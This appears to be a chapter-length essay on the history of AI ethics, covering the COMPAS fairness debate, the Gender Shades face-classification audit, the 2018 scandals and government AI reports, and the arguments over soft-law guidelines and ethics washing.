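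In the Broward County data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended by ProPublica's count. With base rates so far apart, a score that was equally reliable for both groups was bound to have unequal error rates of some kind. But the difference in base rates explains only part of the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates. If the score's positive predictive value and false negative rate had been the same for both groups, the false positive rate for black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. It was 1.9 times as high, mainly because COMPAS also labelled a larger share of black reoffenders high risk.

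Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a similar result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions. Scores must match the actual rate of reoffending in each group, so that 70 per cent of the people who score 70 per cent reoffend. The average score of those who reoffend must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of those who do not. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the score, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risks by intuition.

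### A choice that accuracy cannot make

Better predictions help. If the example score improved to a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the false positive rates would fall to 10 and about 7 per cent, and the gap between the groups would shrink from 14 percentage points to 3. But group A's rate would still be one and a half times group B's, because that ratio depends only on the base rates. Unless the predictions are perfect, somebody has to decide which inequality to accept. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

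The right choice depends on what the prediction is for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three uses. When a court decides whom to detain, a false positive jails someone who would not have committed a crime, so equal false positive rates matter most. When a medical screening test only leads to further examination, missing a sick patient is the more serious mistake, and equal false negative rates may matter more. When a doctor applies one threshold to every patient, a given score needs to mean the same thing for all of them.

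Chouldechova worked out the effect of a high-risk label that brings a harsher penalty. If the label added a year to a defendant's sentence, then at the error rates ProPublica reported, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve on average about two and a half months longer than their white counterparts. If the label brought drug treatment or help with housing instead, white reoffenders would be the ones with a complaint, since they would go without that help more often than black reoffenders.

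The mathematics also takes the base rates as given, but there is reason to doubt them. ProPublica and Northpointe both measured reoffending by arrests. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the recorded base rates differ by more than the conduct does. A score can then predict arrests equally well for both groups while overstating how dangerous black defendants are, and neither side's preferred measure would reveal the error.

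Some researchers think their colleagues have made too much of the impossibility results. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports a study of 18 real datasets which found that many models come close to satisfying several fairness measures at once if small disparities are acceptable, and it takes this as evidence that the theorems often overstate the practical conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues had already shown that a model can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only when its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) adds that the further apart the base rates are, the more fairness a model must give up to predict equally well. The conflict may therefore be small for a lender whose groups repay at similar rates, but it is serious for a court with Broward County's figures.

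### Gender Shades

The dispute over COMPAS concerned a score that was about equally accurate overall for both groups. In February 2018, at the first FAT* conference, Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, presented a study that found a different fault. The products they studied had average accuracy that looked respectable, but worked well for some people and badly for others.

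Buolamwini and Gebru tested programs that look at a photograph of a face and report whether the person is male or female. The usual test sets could not show whether such programs worked for everyone, because most of the people in them had lighter skin. The share was about 80 per cent in a set released by the US government and 86 per cent in another common set. The researchers therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose because many of the members were women. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers called the three lightest types "lighter" and the other three "darker". In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The table gives the percentage of faces that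 each product got wrong.

| | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Microsoft's product was 94 per cent accurate overall, but that figure hid the fact that it misclassified one in five darker-skinned women. Splitting the results by sex alone or by skin colour alone would also have understated the problem. The error rate was 10.7 per cent for all women and 12.9 per cent for all people with darker skin, well below the rate for darker-skinned women.

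To check whether the results were due to sharper European portraits, the researchers looked separately at South Africa's portraits, which were of good quality and included people of many skin types. Everyone Microsoft's product misclassified in that group was a darker-skinned woman, and the other two products also did worst on darker-skinned women. The study could not establish the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that skin colour might be correlated with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the vendors' training data, which the vendors had not described.

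*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Overall error had fallen too, so the companies had not traded accuracy for fairness. The study also tested two companies that the first had not named. Amazon's product misclassified 31 per cent of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22 per cent, close to the other three's original rates. This suggests that publicity prompted the improvements, although nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too.

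Vendors' own figures had to be read with care. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women after its update, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 per cent. IBM had counted only answers its program gave with at least 99 per cent confidence.

Deciding whether a politician is male or female is also a much easier and less consequential task than identifying a suspect, and progress in classifying gender did not automatically carry over to identification. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition programs in 2019, many wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white. Equal accuracy would not have satisfied everyone, since a system that recognises all faces equally well is a more effective tool of surveillance. In June 2020, during protests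 over racial injustice, IBM left the face recognition business, and Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year.

### The same problems in newer systems

Gender Shades described a fault that engineers could repair once somebody had measured it. Inherited bias has been harder to fix. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), Sariola and colleagues adjusted a set of hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. The usual measures then showed parity, but data from audit studies, which test directly whether employers treat similar applicants differently, still showed a disparity of about 10 per cent. A measure that takes past hiring decisions as the correct answers cannot detect prejudice in those decisions.

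Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from far more text than Word2Vec did, written by people with the same habits. Developers train the models further to discourage offensive answers, so the "homemaker" result of 2016 doesn't show how biased a model is in 2026. But it shows why a model can acquire a stereotype that no developer chose, and why a polite answer is weak evidence that the stereotype is gone. A better test would be to give the model CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare its recommendations.

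Such a test covers only one task, however, and a language model can perform thousands. ProPublica could count errors because each defendant had one score and one later record. Someone auditing a chatbot that both ranks applicants and drafts medical advice has to choose the task, the groups and the definition of an error before counting anything. *The Pokémon Theorem* proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair, even one that only accepts or rejects people.

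The conflict between fairness measures also applies to a language model when an employer or a court uses it to sort people, because Chouldechova's formula does not depend on the kind of program. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still tells practitioners to choose their trade-off explicitly, according to the setting. That choice is harder to inspect in a large language model than it was in COMPAS, because the model is more opaque. Northpointe could have published a formula that a statistician could read, whereas the developer of a large language model could publish every weight without helping a rejected applicant understand the decision.

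## How did ethical risk reach the centre of policy debate?

Between 2016 and 2019 the ethics of AI moved from specialist workshops into government strategies and summit declarations. This shift began before the scandals of March 2018, the obvious explanation for it. Governments had commissioned several of their best-known reports in 2017, when they wanted an AI industry and worried that the public would distrust it. Much of the ethical content in those reports came from proposals that researchers, regulators and campaigners had already written. The scandals broke as the reports were being finished, and gave them a larger audience.

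### Cambridge Analytica

On 17 March 2018, British and American newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. A few hundred thousand people had taken a personality quiz through an app that also collected data about their friends. Facebook later put the total at up to 87 million. The consultancy used the data to predict voters' personalities, so that a campaign could show different advertisements to an anxious person and an outgoing one.

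This probably did not work. Britain's Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, concluded in 2020 that the company had mostly used ordinary commercial methods and that some of its own staff doubted the methods' accuracy. The scandal was mainly about consent, since most of those affected had never opened the quiz. It became an AI story because machine learning gave companies a use for data that had seemed harmless, such as the pages people had "liked".

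### The crash in Tempe

The next evening, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents without assigning blame, traced what went wrong second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

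The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, investigators found that the design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. The car could no longer stop in time, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard only to make a crash less severe, leaving that to the human operator.

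The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her less hard.

Uber had made such a lapse more likely and more dangerous. It had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked the recordings of the remaining operator. It had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Arizona did not review companies' safety plans before they tested on public roads, and the federal government only invited companies to submit safety assessments.

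The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired as contributing factors. All six of its recommendations went to organisations: Uber, Arizona, the federal road safety agency and an association of state vehicle officials. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber and charged only the operator, Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

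Nine days before the crash, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an independent panel that advises the European Commission, published its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018). It asked whether humans in automated systems would become moral "crumple zones", there "just to absorb liability". It also criticised the debate about self-driving cars for dwelling on "trolley problems", in which a car must choose whom to kill, and neglecting the design decisions that lead up to an accident. The Tempe crash supports both points. The car faced no dilemma, and the choices that mattered were about braking, staffing and supervision, which Uber had made before that evening.

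### Police, border and army contracts

In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published documents showing that Amazon had supplied its face recognition service to police in Orlando, Florida, and to a sheriff's office in Oregon. In July the ACLU used the service to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and it wrongly matched 28 members. People of colour made up about 40 per cent of the false matches but only 20 per cent of Congress. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default setting, which accepts a match at 80 per cent confidence. It said it advised police to set a much higher threshold, but it left the choice to them. In May 2019 San Francisco banned its own agencies from using face recognition.

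Technology workers were also protesting by then. In June 2018, while the US government was separating migrant families at the Mexican border, more than 100 Microsoft employees asked the company to stop working for Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Microsoft replied that the contract covered email, calendars and documents, although the company had earlier suggested that the agency could use its cloud service for face recognition. More than 650 Salesforce employees objected to their company's sales to Customs and Border Protection, and Amazon workers objected to sales to police. In February 2019, Microsoft employees protested against a contract to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets for combat.

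At the time, the companies kept all of these contracts except Project Maven, a military contract that Google decided not to renew. The protests may have had more effect on what companies said and how they organised themselves. Microsoft's president called for regulation of face recognition in July 2018, and Salesforce set up an office for the ethical use of its products. None of this could have influenced the main European reports, which governments had already published.

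### What governments asked for

The Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2016. It saw no need for a general law on AI and instead asked regulators to adapt existing rules, such as those for cars and drones. It also asked agencies to check that systems making important decisions about people were effective and fair, and asked universities to teach ethics alongside AI. The report's list of risks included unsafe vehicles, lost jobs, autonomous weapons and biased scores in criminal courts, with ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS cited for the last of these.

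The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies went further in its statement of 9 March 2018, which set out nine principles, from human dignity to sustainability, and called for an international legal and ethical framework. The group wanted governments to settle who pays when an automated system causes damage. It also raised the possibility of two new rights, a right to meaningful human contact and a right not to be profiled, measured or "nudged". Its concerns included opaque systems, political manipulation, social scoring and "ethics shopping", in which companies move their work to places with lower standards.

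In France, the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani led a mission on national AI strategy. His report, *For a Meaningful AI*, proposed an ethics committee that could advise the state on its own choices, including AI for surveillance and France's position on autonomous weapons. It also called for research into explaining "black box" systems and for public debate about what AI should be used for.

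On 16 April 2018, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK*, which proposed a voluntary code of five principles and an outside body to check on the organisations that signed it. The committee thought a law specific to AI would be inappropriate at that stage. But it said nobody should deploy a system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system could generate a full explanation of its decisions, even if this meant delaying some uses of deep neural networks. It also named prejudice in training data, data monopolies, job losses, fake video and criminal misuse as risks.

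The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), published on 25 April, was mostly about money and skills. It asked the EU's public and private sectors to raise AI investment from an estimated €4–5 billion in 2017 to at least €20 billion by the end of 2020. It also named liability and biased decisions as ethical risks and planned guidance on product liability. insideHPC (2018), a computing news site, reported that the Commission had also promised ethical guidelines by the end of the year.

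The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, was the only one of these responses with legal force. It covers the use of personal data, with or without AI. A bank that uses a loan-scoring program must have a lawful ground for processing applicants' data, and must assess the risks beforehand if they are likely to be high. If the program rejects an applicant without human involvement, the applicant can generally contest the decision and have a person review it. Regulators can fine companies up to 4 per cent of their worldwide turnover. But the rights under the GDPR belong mostly to individuals, and a rejected applicant cannot tell from one refusal whether the program treats women worse than men.

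Leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, followed in June with the *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Its twelve commitments included promoting "human-centric AI", protecting privacy, retraining workers and encouraging voluntary codes of conduct. It mentioned bias, harmful stereotypes, security, liability and "potential misuse", but not elections, policing or weapons.

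### Did the scandals force governments to act?

Most of these texts were complete, or well under way, before the scandals broke.

| Response | What was in place by 16 March 2018 | Published or took effect |
|---|---|---|
| European ethics group's statement | The finished text | 9 March 2018 |
| Villani report | The six-month mission had ended on 8 March | 29 March 2018 |
| House of Lords report | Printing order of 13 March | 16 April 2018 |
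| European Commission strategy | A request from EU leaders in October 2017 | 25 April 2018 |
| GDPR | The whole law, adopted in 2016 | 25 May 2018 |
| G7 vision | A ministers' declaration from Turin in 2017 | June 2018 |

Villani had begun work in September 2017, and the law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), described his report as "finally released". Even the Commission's promise of ethics guidelines came before the scandals. WiredGov, a site that carries government announcements, posted a notice of the promise at a web address dated 12 March.

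Later documents show the scandal's effects. *G7 nations agree on a 'common vision' for AI* (2018) reports that when G7 ministers met in Montreal at the end of March, a Canadian minister said the abuse of Facebook data had come up in their discussions. *Algorithms in decision-making*, a UK House of Commons committee report of 23 May, describes the clearest legal consequence. After Britain's data regulator met delays in investigating Cambridge Analytica, the government amended a data protection bill to give the regulator stronger powers to demand information. The government could do this quickly because the bill was already before Parliament.

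The Uber crash had less effect on government. Uber suspended its tests, and later put a second operator back in its cars and monitored operators' attention in real time. Arizona did much less. Twenty months after Herzberg's death, the NTSB criticised the state for still not having developed a process to approve tests, which suggests that the scandal had not put enough pressure on officials to act.

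The explanation is more convincing if it includes the smaller controversies that had been accumulating since 2016. The White House had read about COMPAS. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence was concerned about a London hospital trust's deal to share data with DeepMind, Google's AI company. That deal had left public bodies unsure what they could share.

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Fast and Horvitz examined thirty years of *New York Times* coverage and found that worries about ethics, jobs and loss of control had grown in recent years, although articles on AI remained more hopeful than fearful. Newspapers also had a commercial reason to cover AI. A *Financial Times* journalist told the Lords that putting robots or AI in a headline guaranteed twice as many clicks.

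Opinion polls cannot show how much the events of March 2018 changed public attitudes to AI. Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans that June for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), and 82 per cent agreed that AI and robots need careful management. Privacy, surveillance and online manipulation ranked high among their concerns, which is unsurprising after Cambridge Analytica. But these people had not answered the same questions before the scandal, so the survey cannot show that the scandal changed their minds.

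### Investment and trust

A more direct motive, economic competition, appears in the strategies themselves. The European Commission cited estimates that private investment in AI in 2016 was €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. Europe could not soon match North American spending, but it could offer products that people trusted, and the Commission argued that its approach to data protection "creates a competitive edge".

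British politicians reasoned in much the same way. Witnesses warned the Lords of a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops, the precedent that had worried British roboticists in 2010. The committee's press notice, *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), presented ethics as the best way to secure an economic boost. Public money arrived at about the same time. In April, Britain announced an AI deal worth almost £1 billion, and European Scientist, an online magazine, reported that France planned to invest €1.5 billion by 2022.

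Several governments were competing for a reputation as leaders in ethical AI. The Lords wanted Britain to be "a pioneer in ethical AI", while the European Commission wanted Europe to lead the world in "cutting-edge, ethical and secure AI". The Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) promoted AI grounded in both human rights and economic growth. Even the Trump administration, which the Lords had described as relatively uninterested in AI, called for both American leadership in AI and public trust in it in an executive order of February 2019.

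A strategy written to attract investors will present ethics and growth as supporting each other, so the places where they conflict are more informative. The G7 leaders promised to promote transparency, but they also listed source code disclosure requirements among the "discriminatory trade practices" they meant to address. Such disclosure could have helped outsiders check commercial secrets like the COMPAS formula. The Lords, by contrast, were willing to delay profitable uses of neural networks.

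Governments wanted both investment and trust, which explains why so many of them wrote about ethics within a few months of each other, and why they did so in their industrial strategies. This explains the GDPR less well, because the Commission had proposed it in 2012, before the race for AI investment began, and it imposed costs on the companies that governments were trying to attract.

### Proposals in waiting

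Politicians who wanted to address ethics could draw on existing proposals. In 2016 a House of Commons committee had recommended a "Council of Data Ethics". The government agreed, and in November 2017 it announced £9 million for a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The committee acknowledged that Stephanie Mathisen of the campaign group Sense about Science had proposed its later inquiry into algorithms when it asked the public for topics.

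In France, the data protection regulator, CNIL, spent 2017 running a public debate with 60 partners, 45 events and about 3,000 participants, according to CNIL's *Algorithms and artificial intelligence*. The resulting report, *How can humans keep the upper hand?*, appeared in December 2017, in time for Villani to cite it. It recommended a national platform for auditing algorithms and ethics committees inside companies. The Commission's planned guidelines likewise built on the principles of the European ethics group, which had surveyed earlier lists by engineers, companies and researchers.

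Public bodies soon wrote many ethical guidelines themselves. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI. Government agencies and intergovernmental organisations had issued 26 of them, and private companies 19.

Governments did not always respond quickly to proposals or adopt everything in them. The Commons committee complained in 2018 that more than two years had passed since the first call for an oversight body. The European ethics group praised the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, had published in 2017. Several of those principles dealt with superintelligence and self-improving systems, but the European group's own nine principles left both out. Experts supplied much of the content of the official reports, and officials chose the parts that suited the systems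 and industries they already had.

### Risks that received little attention

In 2026 much of the policy debate concerns people losing control of capable AI agents and AI that helps attackers break into computers or make biological weapons. The 2016 White House report concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent machines should have little influence on current policy. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence also thought the real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". Neither the European ethics group nor the G7 mentioned biological weapons. The European group insisted on "meaningful human control", but it was mainly concerned that owners of weapons and vehicles might delegate too much to them, and less that software might work around its operators.

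This order of priorities was reasonable for 2018, when most AI products did one kind of task and some were already harming people. But several of these documents were meant to guide policy for years, and the order was less reasonable as preparation for what came next. Cyberattacks received more attention than loss of control. The Lords cited a February 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which warned of automated email fraud. They asked that applicants for research funding show how others might misuse their work. They also foresaw that convincing fake video would become cheap, and feared a world "where nothing we see or hear can be taken on trust".

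Self-driving cars, by contrast, were among the leading examples of ethical risk in 2018 but are now mostly a matter for transport regulators. The NTSB is investigating a collision between a Waymo car and a student pedestrian, who suffered minor injuries, and the federal road safety agency opened its own inquiry in January 2026.

The Lords had also asked the government to hold a global summit on AI ethics in London by the end of 2019. Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but its subject was AI safety, and the agenda included the risk of humans losing control of AI.

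## Why did organisations write guidelines instead of waiting for laws?

The EU had already responded to the worries of 2018 with a law, the GDPR, but governments, companies and professional bodies far more often wrote guidelines, a form of soft law. According to Tech Monitor, researchers at Arizona State University counted 634 soft-law programmes for AI from 2001 to 2019, about 90 per cent of them created from 2017 onwards. Defenders of soft law say that nobody yet knew enough to write good statutes and that the technology was developing too quickly to wait for them. Critics say that technology companies promoted ethics to avoid legislation. There is evidence for both explanations, and many companies probably had both motives.

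### The case for soft law

A legislature can take years to pass a law, while a company can replace an AI product in months. This mismatch is commonly called the "pacing problem", a term the American law professor Gary Marchant uses in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. He adds that AI fits poorly with how governments divide their work. A company can sell the same image-recognition software to a hospital, a carmaker and a police force, each with a different regulator. Regulators also deal mostly with health, safety and the environment, so risks such as algorithmic bias or mass unemployment may fall outside their responsibilities.

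David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a further difficulty, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot tell what harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, people and businesses rely on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a 2005 law requiring lenders to publish the rules behind their credit scores would have suited a program with thirty handwritten rules, but it would have done little for an applicant whose score came from millions of fitted weights. If the legislature had instead waited until every bank used programs with fitted weights, the banks would have had staff, contracts and existing loans that depended on those programs, and good reason to resist a new law.

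Guidelines offer a way around the dilemma because organisations can revise them easily. BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, from a London institute for legal research, calls soft law a "living laboratory", where people can try out ideas such as algorithm audits before legislators adopt them. Marchant similarly argues in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* that people can see what works and abandon what does not. Statutes are harder to abandon, and Thierer (2022), an American policy analyst, lists the "near-permanence of regulation" among the reasons for relying on soft law, though even he calls soft law the second-best option.

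Guidelines can also apply across borders more easily than statutes. Jobin and colleagues collected 84 documents, 16 of them from international issuers. One of these was a joint statement on AI in radiology by seven professional societies from Europe and North America. No single legislature could have bound the members of all seven societies, and a treaty would have taken far longer.

These are good reasons to avoid detailed technical rules in a young field, but weaker reasons to avoid law altogether. A law about outcomes can outlast several generations of technology. The American ban on sex discrimination in lending dates from 1974 and applies to a machine-learned credit score as much as to a loan officer. Legislators could also move fast when they wanted to, as San Francisco's did when they banned face recognition. Marchant's own example, nanotechnology, can support either side. He recalls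 people insisting fifteen years earlier that only binding law would be enough, and the United States still had no law specific to the subject. That may mean legislatures are too slow to wait for, or that soft law reduced the pressure on them to act.

Marchant accepts that soft law is hard to enforce. He finds that it works better when people see it as legitimate and when somebody can enforce it indirectly. For example, a research funder can refuse grants to scientists who ignore a code. When a company writes its own principles and judges its own compliance, people have little reason to see the principles as legitimate, and outsiders have little power to enforce them.

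### Six motives

The pacing problem may explain why legislators held back, but not why a software company or the government of Malta would write an ethics document. *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?* (Schiff, Biddle and colleagues, 2020) examined 88 such documents and proposed six motives for writing them. *Global AI Ethics Documents* (Schiff, Laas and colleagues, 2022) expanded the scheme. The examples below come from these two papers.

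| Motive | What the organisation wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Benefits to society and less harm | The IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), 294 pages on subjects such as human rights, accountability and misuse |
| Competitive advantage | Economic or political gain | China's 2017 plan for AI, "the new focus of international competition" |
| Strategic planning | Change inside the organisation or country | Qatar's 2019 blueprint for building up its own AI research |
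| Strategic intervention | Change in outside laws, markets or opinion | Microsoft's *The Future Computed* (2018), a short book that advises governments to let AI mature before they write rules for it |
| Signalling responsibility | A reputation for good conduct | Denmark's 2019 strategy, with its proposed label to help consumers find responsible businesses |
| Signalling leadership | A reputation for being ahead | Mexico's 2018 strategy, with its pride in being the first Latin American country in "this elite club" |

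The Danish label illustrates only how a reputation for ethics could win customers. Schiff and colleagues did not accuse any particular organisation of signalling responsibility.

The first two motives are goals, the next two are ways of reaching them, and the last two concern what other people think, so an organisation can have several at once. Microsoft might ask governments to wait because a law would cost it money, because it believes a hasty law would do harm, or for both reasons. A company that has paid for outside audits may also want its customers to know about them, and this does not make the audits a sham. Schiff and colleagues therefore reject a simple division into sincere and disingenuous documents. But they had no systematic way to find out an author's real motives, so their scheme lists the possibilities without measuring how common each one was.

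### Ethics as an escape from law

The best-known version of the critics' case is *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*, which Rodrigo Ochigame published in The Intercept in December 2019. Ochigame argues that companies promoted "ethical AI" because it led to voluntary principles or required technical adjustments that hardly affect profits, rather than to restrictions or bans. He had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab until that August, when he left after its director, Joichi Ito, admitted taking money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

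Ochigame's example is face recognition. While San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville passed bans, Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law that would require tests for bias. Large firms may even prefer a mild law to none, since they can afford compliance staff and their smaller rivals cannot. Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* points out that the heads of Google, IBM, Tesla and other companies have called for more regulation of AI. On Ochigame's account, such calls don't prove good faith unless we know which regulation the company would accept.

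He also points to a series of company announcements in 2018 and early 2019, when the same companies were in trouble over their contracts and data. The table shows his dates side by side.

| Company | Controversy (2018) | Ethics initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | June: contract with immigration enforcement | January 2018: ethical principles, beginning with fairness |
| Facebook | March: Cambridge Analytica | May 2018: a commitment to ethical AI and a tool to search for bias |
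| Google | March: Pentagon contract | June 2018: "responsible practices" |
| IBM | September: secret work with New York police | September 2018: a tool to check data and models for bias |
| Amazon | May: face recognition for police | March 2019: joint funding of a $20 million research programme on fairness |

Facebook and Google made their announcements after public controversies. But Microsoft published its principles five months before its own controversy, and IBM had already issued principles in January 2017. SAP, Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica also published guidelines in 2018, and none of them appears in Ochigame's list of controversies. Public anger probably hastened some announcements, but others were already being prepared.

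### The Partnership on AI and the $27 million fund

Ochigame's most direct evidence concerns the Partnership on AI. Microsoft, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded it in 2016 to study AI and set out good practice. Universities and campaign groups also joined, including the Media Lab and the ACLU. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to help with a statement on a California bill that would end cash bail and expand the use of risk scores to decide who stayed in jail before trial. Ochigame and his colleagues opposed such scores altogether. They objected that the draft statement treated the problem as a technical one that better data could solve. The final version added that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing.

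Ochigame calls this a meek concession, and an easy one, because none of the big member companies sold risk scores for use before trial. But that also weakens his case, because the companies had little to gain from the bill. They may have wanted to establish technical standards as the right answer to bias in general, which would have helped them with face recognition. Or the staff may have thought that California would use the scores anyway and should use them well.

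His other evidence is harder to dismiss. Ito complained in a private message that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say". At a meeting in January 2019, Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and the Partnership's founding co-chair, discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing", though both said they had begun with nobler intentions. Access Now, a digital rights group, later left the Partnership, explaining that it had not found that the Partnership "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies" (quoted in Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020, *The Grey Hoodie Project*).

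The evidence that the $27 million Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, which supported work at MIT and Harvard, was meant to win allies for the industry is weaker. Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) lists $10 million each from Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, and Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay's founder. The Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta gave $1 million each. No technology company was among the donors, but the fund did have ties to the industry. Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board, and the fund's first director had led Google's public policy on AI. The first $7.6 million went to nine organisations to strengthen "the voice of civil society", according to the MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*.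 Such grants would be an odd way to win allies for the industry, although a donor can also shape a field by choosing which critics to support.

### Wagner and the missing red lines

Ben Wagner (2018) argued in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* that politicians who could not or would not regulate were treating ethics as the "easy" option, and that ethics had become "the new 'industry self-regulation'". He describes a conference at which a member of DeepMind's ethics team insisted that the company behaved ethically, and blamed the British government for the fact that the health data of 1.6 million people had been shared with DeepMind without a legal basis.

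Wagner was equally critical of the European Commission, which planned to base its ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter is already law, so he asked why the Commission did not enforce it in digital technology. A right that is restated in a guideline becomes what he calls a "potential" right. Nobody can go to court over it, and the Commission might make it binding only after companies had violated it often and publicly.

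The philosopher Thomas Metzinger was one of 52 experts whom the Commission appointed to write those EU guidelines. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the group asked him and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They proposed several, including the scoring of citizens and automated identification of people by their faces. Industry members pressed to remove the term, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text. Companies held 23 of the 52 seats, or 26 including their lobby groups, while only four members were experts in ethics.

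Metzinger called this ethics washing, and thought that the companies wanted to delay or prevent laws. The group's timetable gives his charge some support. The group was also supposed to advise the Commission on regulation, but it stopped discussing this in November 2018 because it feared it wouldn't finish the guidelines on time. The delay suited companies that saw little need for stricter laws, though this doesn't prove that they planned it.

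Pressure to cut material also came from academics. The group dropped a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that escape human control, after Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to resign over it. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *“Ethics washing” made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text in the world on the subject. The mathematician Häggström (2019), who had helped him draft passages that the group left out, shared his disappointment.

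### Who pays the ethicists?

Companies that fund the people who write about AI ethics may not need to write the guidelines themselves. Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the published CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto, and recorded any money from 14 large technology companies. The table covers the professors whose funding they could determine.

| Professors | Had a grant or award from the companies | Had any financial tie, including a student fellowship or past job |
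|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one paper on AI ethics since 2015 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

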